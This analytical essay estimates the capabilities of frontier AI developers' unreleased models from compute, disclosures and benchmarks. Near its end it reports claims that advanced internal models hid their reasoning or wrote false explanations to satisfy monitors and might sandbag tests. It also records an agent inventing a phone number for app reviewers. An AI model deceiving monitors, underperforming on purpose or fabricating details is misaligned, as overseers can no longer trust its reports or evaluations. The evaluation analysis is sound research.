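The middle figure is about 2,000 times the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. The high figure, which is the appropriate upper bound, is 15 times the low one. Uncertainty about power accounts for a factor of two in that range. The rest comes from uncertainty about the length of the run and the speed of the chips, which satellite images don't show.

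The bound covers one run at one site on one date. A developer could combine several sites, and Epoch AI counts 99 with a combined 15.7 GW, about 17 times as much as Colossus 2. The computing power of the largest site has also doubled every seven months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a bound from last spring may already be too low. The owner of a site is not always the developer using it. Epoch AI lists Musk's company as the owner of the older Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user.

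### Computing in orbit

SpaceX and others hope to put data centres in orbit, where outsiders would find no building permits to read. But everything in orbit got there on a rocket, which gives a simple upper bound:

power in orbit ≤ number of launches × payload mass × power per kilogram

Fifty launches of a rocket that can lift 100 tonnes could put 500 MW of computing in orbit, about half the power of Colossus 2, if a finished satellite supports 100 watts of computing per kilogram. At 20 watts per kilogram, the total would be only 100 MW. Observers can count launches and look up a rocket's capacity, so power per kilogram is the main uncertainty. On the ground, an Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, or nearly 90 watts per kilogram. A satellite would also need solar panels and radiators, so 100 watts per kilogram looks optimistic with today's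 hardware.

The missing launches at Tyuratam in 1960 were weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union could build a missile base without launching anything. Computers have to be launched to reach orbit, so if there have been no launches, there is no computing in orbit. If there have been some, the formula gives a ceiling that holds even if every kilogram was computing hardware. The true figure could be far lower, since most of the payload might be ordinary communications satellites.

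### How much performance compute explains

A cap on compute is useful only if compute limits what a model can do. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

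ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, corrected for guessing. The period term measures improvements shared across the field, the developer term measures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times as much compute raises the left side by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by 2.2, so a model that scored 50% would score 69%.

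Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the data, to compute. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end, the figure is 88%. They therefore summarise scale as explaining 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation, because most are smaller models that differ in many other ways.

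The frontier result depends heavily on compute figures that nobody outside the companies knows. For 16 models, including the large private ones, the study took parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. These imply that OpenAI used 10²⁷·⁶ (about 4 × 10²⁷) FLOP to train GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's record of data centres suggests this figure is too high. In the five months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the largest site on record had the computing power of about 100,000 H100s. At 35% of its top speed, such a site would have needed about 22 months for the run. OpenAI could have spread the work over several sites, but would have needed about four of that size to finish in six months.

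Between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, the left side of the equation rose by 2.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, −1.3 to the individual model and the rest to other progress. If GPT-4.5 actually used a tenth of the estimated compute, and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1 and the model's would rise to −0.5. Compute would still account for most of the gain. Mertens and colleagues also found the same pattern when they repeated the analysis without the 16 doubtful models, but those are the models outsiders most want to know about.

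### Why a cap on compute is a loose cap on capability

The same study found large differences in how well developers use their compute. Between the first and last parts of the data, improvements shared by the whole field made each operation 7.5 times as effective, or about 3.5 times a year. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Errors in the compute figures must account for some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

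These factors quickly loosen a bound. Suppose a developer's public model scores 50%, and outsiders know its hidden model used exactly ten times as much compute. Compute alone would predict 69%. If the hidden model also benefits from a year of shared progress, the prediction rises to 77%. If the public model was one of the company's least efficient and the hidden one is among its best, the prediction rises to 92%.

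Estimates of the rate of progress vary too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months, or an improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Mertens and colleagues found much larger gains at low levels of performance. The compute needed for a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, would capture such gains more directly than compute does, but developers rarely publish it.

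DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows that developers can now get more capability from a given amount of compute. It was trained with less than half of Epoch AI's central estimate of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, yet DeepSeek reports that it beat GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks. The calculation for V4-Pro covers only its initial training on text, not the later training that taught it to reason or the extra compute it uses to think before it answers.

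Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models from their main analysis because they had no data on that extra computing. But developers had already begun to rely on it. Epoch AI has argued that OpenAI probably used less training compute for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, a clearly weaker model released six months earlier. An observer watching for a larger training run as the sign of a better OpenAI model would have missed GPT-5.

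## Anthropic's unreleased models in 2026

Outsiders can learn more about a hidden model from its developer's documents than from satellite images of a data centre. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic disclosed, or let METR disclose, facts about at least seven models it had not made generally available. Two of them were only about three weeks of progress ahead of public models of the same date. But on 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI were far more capable than anything the public could use.

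### A system card without a general release

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It published the system card on 7 April, 42 days later, so Shlegeris's figure of about a month was slightly low. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available. Only a limited group of partners could use Mythos Preview, and only to defend software.

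Anthropic's stated reason was that the model was too good at hacking. It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. But Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous models, had not required it to hold the model back, so it was free to decide differently next time.

A shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision too, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. The Decoder reported that the leaked drafts described the model as "very expensive for us to serve", which fits this explanation.

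The table compares some of the scores in the card with those of public models at the time, in percent.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 (public) | Mythos Preview | Better of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (public) |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (olympiad mathematics) | 42.3 | 97.6 | 95.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 53.4 | 77.8 | 57.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 40.0 | 56.8 | 44.4 |
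| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| MMMLU (general knowledge in many languages) | 91.1 | 92.7 | 92.6–93.6 |

In olympiad mathematics, Mythos Preview was 55 points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, but OpenAI was already selling a model that was almost as good. A developer's release gap can therefore be very large while the public misses out on little, if a rival sells something similar. On software repairs, however, neither rival had a public model within 20 points of Mythos Preview. The last two rows are weaker evidence of the gap's size, because Opus 4.6 already scored above 91% and even a perfect model would have gained less than nine points.

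Anthropic wrote little about the training data beyond calling it a "proprietary mix" of web pages, other datasets and model-generated text. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained that the company had not compared Mythos Preview with ordinary tools for finding software flaws, or reported how often the model raised false alarms. A model that finds five real flaws is much less useful if it also reports 95 false ones.

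On the same day, Anthropic published a separate risk assessment, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), with some passages removed. Anthropic said it cut text that could help people misuse AI, and commercially sensitive text that had too little public benefit. Technical employees could read the full version, and Anthropic promised to show it to some outside reviewers and ask whether the cuts were appropriate.

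In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5 for invited organisations. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), the two models have identical weights, but Fable 5 has filters that block more requests. Fable 5 users therefore get the same capabilities as Mythos 5 users on most tasks, but less hacking ability than the weights can provide. The blogger doubts that this restriction protects anyone, because he considers GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, equally capable.

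### Model 2

On 14 August, Anthropic published the 186-page Risk Report that revealed Model 2. It issues these reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). This one covered events up to 15 July, so its newest information was already a month old.

Anthropic called Model 2 "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 and gave two measurements, both of which Mowshowitz discusses. Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% on that test, higher than its successor Mythos 5, so a difference of a few points may not mean much, but Model 2 beat Mythos Preview by eight points.

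Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't bother to give it a wide range of skills. He also infers that the model was several releases ahead for internal purposes, citing Anthropic's remark that it was a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That remark puts an upper limit on the improvement, but it isn't evidence that the improvement came close to the limit.

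The report's core risks were AI systems causing harm on their own, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. He found it odd that they did not include hacking, the ability that had kept Mythos Preview from general release.

Outside review took much longer. According to METR's *Updates*, its reviews of two parts of the report came out on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after the report itself. Until then, the public could not have known that METR thought the published text understated Anthropic's acceleration.

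### What METR could publish

METR's own investigation, also published on 5 November, added two more recent models and one very old one. The Indian Express gives the months when Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training.

| Model | Earliest known date | First official disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 24 February (staff use) | 7 April | 6 weeks |
| Model 2 | July (end of training) | 14 August | 2 to 6 weeks |
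| Model 3 | August–September (end of training) | 5 November | 5 to 14 weeks |
| Model 4 | September–October (end of training) | 5 November | 1 to 9 weeks |
| "Unreleased 2022" | 2022 | 5 November | Nearly 4 years or more |

The 2022 model would be far out of date by now. The secret lasted much longer than any lead the model might have given, as with GCHQ's encryption.

METR wrote a report of about 100 pages after seeing benchmark scores for internal models, records of training compute and staff surveys, and interviewing about 15 key employees. Anthropic held back a few items as too sensitive. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic then removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including a detailed description of the data METR had seen. The model names in the report are substitutes for Anthropic's real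 codenames, so outsiders can't match them with names they hear elsewhere.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

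The unreleased models affected estimates of how fast Anthropic was improving. In September, in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company put its pace at 1.5 or more times the old one. It raised this to 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 because it included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains. The internal models make it harder to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then carried on at its old pace, which Mowshowitz writes one could argue from the public models alone.

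Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold that the company described as compressing two years of progress into one. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold. METR estimates that the past year saw almost exactly two years' worth of progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

### From points to weeks

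METR's chart plots each model's score on Anthropic's index against a date. Two days after it appeared, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, measured the gaps. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models with the same dates. The recent trend on the chart is about 29 points a year, so dividing the gap by the rate gives:

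1.65 ÷ 29 × 52 ≈ 3 weeks

The August Risk Report supports this reading of the chart. Its 1.5-point gap for Model 2 equals 2.7 weeks of progress at the same rate. Mowshowitz called it about a month, which would be right at 18 points a year. But both figures are based on Anthropic's scores, so their agreement doesn't show that the scores are right.

The rate is also uncertain. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15. METR's 95% interval for that multiple is 1.5 to 2.8, which gives a new rate of 23 to 43 points a year and a gap of two to four weeks.

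Errors in the scores could matter more. The error bars are very big, as dprkay notes. If each score has a standard error of just one point and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2, or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval for the gap then runs from 1.1 points behind the public model to 4.4 points ahead, and the upper end corresponds to a lead of eight weeks. Some errors probably affect both models equally and cancel out, but the chart is still too imprecise to distinguish a one-week lead for Anthropic from a six-week one.

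Mythos Preview had a much bigger lead, although Anthropic had announced the model. In its card for Claude Opus 4.7, a public model released later, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the straight line through its earlier models and Opus 4.7 one point above that line. Mythos Preview was therefore between four and five points ahead of Opus 4.7, or about four months of progress at the rate before Mythos.

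dprkay gives no gap for Model 4, but we can estimate it roughly from Opus 5.5, which dates from late September and lies close to the recent trend. If Model 4 was also on the trend and finished in late October, it was about five weeks, or three points, ahead of Opus 5.5. It could well be further ahead, since dprkay remarks on how well it scored.

### Why Anthropic's index is not Epoch AI's

An index of this kind needs a formula for how a model will do on a benchmark. A common choice is:

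expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. The person calculating the index looks for the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results. But the formula predicts the same scores if she doubles every C and D and halves every s, or if she adds 100 to every C and D. The data therefore don't determine the size of a point or the position of zero. She has to choose them, and two people who choose differently will get different numbers for the same model.

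The indexes also use different tests. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd writes that Anthropic's index probably includes a larger set of internal benchmarks. He reports that outsiders who estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's index found it on the existing trend, whereas Anthropic's index put it well above. The outsiders' estimate could be wrong, but the results would also differ if the model were unusually good at the tasks Anthropic likes to test. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic changed the wording to distinguish its "internal fork" from the public leaderboard, evidently to avoid confusion.

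Adding 1.65 points to a public model's score on Epoch AI's leaderboard therefore wouldn't give Model 2's score. Weeks are safer to compare than points. If Anthropic had made its points half as large, the gap would be 3.3 points and the rate 58 points a year, which still gives three weeks. But the number of weeks also depends on the choice of tests.

### The Axios report

Axios's sources described much larger gaps. Business Today describes the unreleased models as "far more capable" than their public counterparts, and NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* reports that their abilities "significantly" exceed those of public systems. Both mention rapid gains in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, but neither gives a score or the number of months by which the models are ahead.

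The companies' replies, reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were about safety. OpenAI had adopted new requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold models back even when this was costly. In these replies, neither company confirmed or disputed the gap.

Two dozen people is a lot for a story like this, but their impressions aren't independent, because colleagues see the same demonstrations and talk to each other. Their impressions may also resemble those in Anthropic's polls, where staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken at face value, those answers would mean the new model is far more capable, but METR gave them little weight.

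### The Riemann hypothesis

The week before the Axios report, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had built with Claude, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). Axios reported that he used an unreleased "research" version of the model.

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex values of s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. If he was right, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much more than the square root of x.

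As of 24 November the proof was an unverified claim. Freedom Bunker, Business Today and Daily Sabah all mention it, but none reports that independent mathematicians or a proof-checking program had confirmed it. Earlier announcements are a reason for caution. In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the most distinguished mathematicians of his time, presented a proof that his colleagues did not accept. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a correct proof, waits at least two years after publication before it considers paying.

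If the proof holds up, it will set a very high lower bound on what Alpöge and the research model can do together. It won't measure the release gap, because nobody has reported giving a released model the same expert help and computing time. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. If he is even roughly right, some of the apparent advantage of unreleased models comes from better elicitation, and a customer with enough money could get part of that advantage from the public version.

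### Whether the accounts conflict

The three-week lead and the phrase "far more capable" may describe different models, which would explain why they seem incompatible. The three-week lead applies to a model that finished training in July and an early version of one that finished in August or September. People who spoke to Axios in late November could have meant Model 4 or a newer model. On the trend of 29 points a year, a model finished on 24 November would be five points, or nine weeks, ahead of Opus 5.5 if Anthropic had released nothing better in the meantime.

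They may also have been thinking of OpenAI, which METR's investigation did not cover. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI has acknowledged that the models that hacked Hugging Face in July included an unreleased one more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. An unreleased OpenAI model also helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. A large gap at OpenAI would justify much of what Axios reported, even if Anthropic's gap was small.

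A small average lead can also conceal a large lead in a single field. Suppose Anthropic's index is the average of five equally weighted fields, and a hidden model equals the public one in four of them. To be 1.65 points ahead on average, it must be 5 × 1.65 = 8.25 points ahead in the fifth, which is about three and a half months of progress. If that field counts for only a tenth of the index, the lead is 16.5 points, or nearly seven months. The lead could be even larger if the hidden model is worse in another field. Model 2 may be a mild example, since it is only slightly ahead on the index but clearly better at substituting for researchers.

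METR was unsure whether the index overstates or understates progress. It warned, in the text that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects. Its worry about easily checked tasks suggests that the index may instead overstate progress. Mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so a proof is weak evidence that a model is equally far ahead in messier work.

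The evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic had a model many months ahead of its public ones in every field during the summer. METR saw internal scores until the end of October, and a lead that size should have shown up in them. The evidence doesn't rule out a lead of several months in mathematics or AI research, or a larger general lead by late November.

The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether models hide things. Anthropic argued in August that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, partly because they were bad at reasoning without writing it down. Axios's sources said the most advanced internal models had concealed their reasoning entirely or written false explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources may have been describing newer Anthropic models, or OpenAI's. If Anthropic's models could mislead their monitors, its internal test scores would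 be a less reliable guide to their abilities, because the models might also be able to underperform on purpose.

### The sceptical reading

Freedom Bunker introduces the Axios story with "AI FUD is back" (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt) and adds in its headline that the insiders "want everyone leashed". A warning that a model is too dangerous to sell also advertises the company that built it, and rules written in response could bind its competitors. Anthropic had another reason to look strong in 2026, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in. Employees who own shares benefit if investors believe in a hidden breakthrough, and outsiders can't test a model without access to it.

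This is a good reason not to treat "far more capable" as a lower bound, but it is a weaker explanation of everyone's behaviour. Some of Axios's sources wanted their employers to stop training new models, which would be costly for those companies and so is hard to explain as promotion. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price for the first time on the morning the story appeared, though share prices fall for many reasons.

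Anthropic's description of Model 2 doesn't fit the theory well either. The company called the model "somewhat more capable" and volunteered that the improvement was smaller than the previous one. A company looking for publicity could have emphasized the 62.8% and left out the 1.5 points.

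## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two scores for it on the same set of puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around the model) and 99.9% with another. The model had the same weights and the same pretraining loss in both tests. The main difference was how much the harness let it remember. A reader who saw only the lower score would have underestimated Astra's ability on these games by 37 points.

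### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and isn't told the rules or the goal. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. This is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

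A model earns credit for finishing a level in few moves:

level score = (human moves ÷ model's moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 50 gets 4%. ARC Prize stops the attempt after 50 moves, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more than early ones. A model gets a small bonus for beating the baseline, but the bonus can't make up for unfinished levels.

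A model could therefore score 62.7% either by finishing every level with 26% more moves than the baseline or by matching humans on about five-eighths of the material and failing the rest. The second is more likely, because ARC Prize found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out a game.

ARC Prize publishes 25 of the games and uses another 55 to test commercial models, whose developers must agree not to keep the data. Both of Astra's scores come from these 55 semi-private games. When the benchmark launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on them, 0.5%.

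### What the harness threw away

At first ARC Prize decided to report official scores without a harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested them on the other public games. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with a harness partly measure the intelligence of the people who design it.

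But even a minimal interface involves choices about what a model can see. In July OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official software. The software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, Sol could see at most 42 complete grids.

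OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI sells access to these settings and ran the test itself, so ARC Prize's later comparison with Astra is better evidence.

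ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

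| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

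The headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Memory mattered more than effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its memory intact but no extra reasoning scored 34 points higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On the games it solved with both harnesses, Astra also used 49% fewer tokens when it could keep its reasoning.

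ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the small differences in the Provider Adapter column mean little. Chance might also explain why Astra did worse at low effort than at none in the Standard harness. The same policy limits a run to $10,000, but all 12 of these runs cost more. A tester who kept to that limit would have had to cut them short.

Both headline scores can be right because they measure Astra under different conditions. The 62.7% score suits comparisons with other companies' models, since they all get the same interface. The 99.9% score is closer to what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own features, and it is the better lower bound on what OpenAI's technology can do.

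TNW reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW did in its own launch coverage. Sol got the 7.8% in the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Sol's 38.3% isn't a fair comparison for the 99.9% either, because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize called the public games easier than the private ones in its paper, but harder in its later testing policy.

With the Provider Adapter harness, ARC Prize is testing Astra together with OpenAI's servers, which keep the model's reasoning between moves. ARC Prize can't see that reasoning, so one could object that the harness gives Astra hidden help. But OpenAI uses the same settings for ordinary work in ChatGPT and Codex, and they helped across a large set of unseen games, so they are very different from a harness that solves one game and fails completely on the next.

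### Tools and prompts

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra built tools for each game, including programs that read the board and searched for good moves. In a maze game with guards, it started with a pathfinding program, added one for combat and another to handle moving patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

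Testers sometimes miss an ability because nobody has prompted the model to use it. Before Astra's release, OpenAI announced that the model had solved ten major open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* reports that two public models, Sol and Claude Fable, then proved one of the results in their ordinary chat interfaces. They may have had an advantage, since a question gives a model more information when people already know it has an answer. Still, part of the apparent release gap was an elicitation gap in publicly available models.

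### How far repeated attempts go

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and 95% in 300. A tester who allowed only one attempt would almost certainly miss the ability.

Fresh runs of one model on one problem, with the same settings, are nearly independent. But p varies between problems, and a tester often knows only the average. A model that scores 20% on a benchmark might have a 20% chance on every problem, in which case ten attempts would raise its score to 89%. Or it might always solve a fifth of the problems and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts would leave its score at 20%. Whenever problems differ in difficulty, using the average p in the formula overstates the benefit of repeated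 attempts.

Attempts may also not be independent because they share a cause of failure, such as a broken tool. If the model can read notes from earlier attempts, later attempts may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose from 652 unsolved problems for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the proof. This makes repeated attempts useful, because nobody has to read the failed ones.

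In the official test, each of five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the setup, which brought its total to five, according to *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
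|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| All others | 0 of 172 | – |

Fourteen of the 192 attempts succeeded, or 7.3%. If every attempt had the same chance of success, regardless of the problem, Astra should have solved about 13 different problems. Instead, its successes were concentrated on only five.

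For the three extra problems, money seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of tries, since every success cost more than the official limit of $300. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all attempts, compared with about $20,000 on the official test, and the model solved two and a half times as many problems.

### What a run of failures proves

If a model fails n independent attempts, the highest chance of success per attempt, p, that is still plausible at the 95% level satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Unless n is small, p is about 3/n. In the missile programme example, the same 3 was the upper limit on the expected number of launches when the observer had seen none.

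The 172 failures put Astra's average chance of success on the remaining problems below about 1.7% per attempt. The limit for any one problem is much looser, because Epoch AI tried most of them only two to five times. For so few attempts, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 78% after two failures and 45% after five, so Astra could have a fair chance on several of these problems.

Even if a model is unlikely to succeed on any single attempt, someone who can make many attempts may still get a success. After 300 failures in a row, a tester can say that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1%. If the chance is just under 1%, a user who makes 1,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

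These limits also apply only to Astra as Epoch AI ran it. The requirement to write proofs in Lean could have caused some of the failures. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematics, but the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines of code because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A model could find an argument like that and run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean.

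By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra had failed 12 of these. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI had produced with an unreleased model and published that month, so Astra's failures did not set an upper bound on what OpenAI could do.

### What the 82% measures

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) claim in the subtitle of *The Capability Frontier* that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. They ran 21 models from nine developers on 16 benchmarks and collected ten answers from each model to every question. They calculated the score a perfect judge would get by picking the best of the 210 answers for each question, at no cost.

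The 82% is the average reduction in the error rate compared with the best single model on each benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 95.2%. One answer from each model cut errors by 66%, so most of the improvement came from combining different models. The result is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about how far one developer's model exceeds its published score.

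Some of the gain comes from the imaginary judge. Each question in GPQA Diamond has four options, so even 210 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one, and the study's score of 100% is no surprise. Terminal-Bench 2.0, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer, is more informative because a model can't easily succeed by guessing. The score on that benchmark rose from 40.8% to 74.2%.

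Fowler and colleagues describe the comparison as cost-matched, but in their detailed results the average cost per question rises from 17 cents to $9.34, about 55 times as much. They think a system that stopped at the first correct answer would be cheaper. Such a system would still need a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Programmers can often run a test, but a doctor with 210 conflicting diagnoses would find it harder to tell which was right.

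### One expensive success

Testers with a fixed budget have to choose between many cheap trials and a few expensive ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmarks need many tasks to measure average performance, but a few long tasks are better for finding out what is possible. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic spent about $20,000 getting its models to write a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. A benchmark of 100 such tasks would cost about $2 million per model.

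In their own test, an AI agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but a person had to step in once, avoidably, because the agent lost track of where it had stored some login details. The agent also invented a phone number to give Apple's reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. An automatic test with no human help might have recorded a failure because of the login problem, which has little to do with whether an AI can make an app.

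Kapoor and colleagues call this looking for an upper bound, meaning the best the agent can do under favourable conditions. A success of this kind is still a lower bound in the sense used for missiles and chips, because the agent might do more with a better harness or a larger budget. They accept that one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again, and that human help makes it harder to separate what the agent did from what people did for it.

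### Old models in new papers

Another problem is that many academic papers test models that are already behind. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published between 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models, and could score 12,668 of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best public model at the time of the test, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. At the recent rate of progress of 15 points a year, 10.45 points is about eight months.

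Some of that is due to price rather than age, since researchers often choose a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available. The estimate also depends on guesses about dates, because fewer than a fifth of the papers give test dates. Among 746 papers that gave a date and covered a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or less than three months. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about which model they test, so the typical gap could lie anywhere between the two figures.

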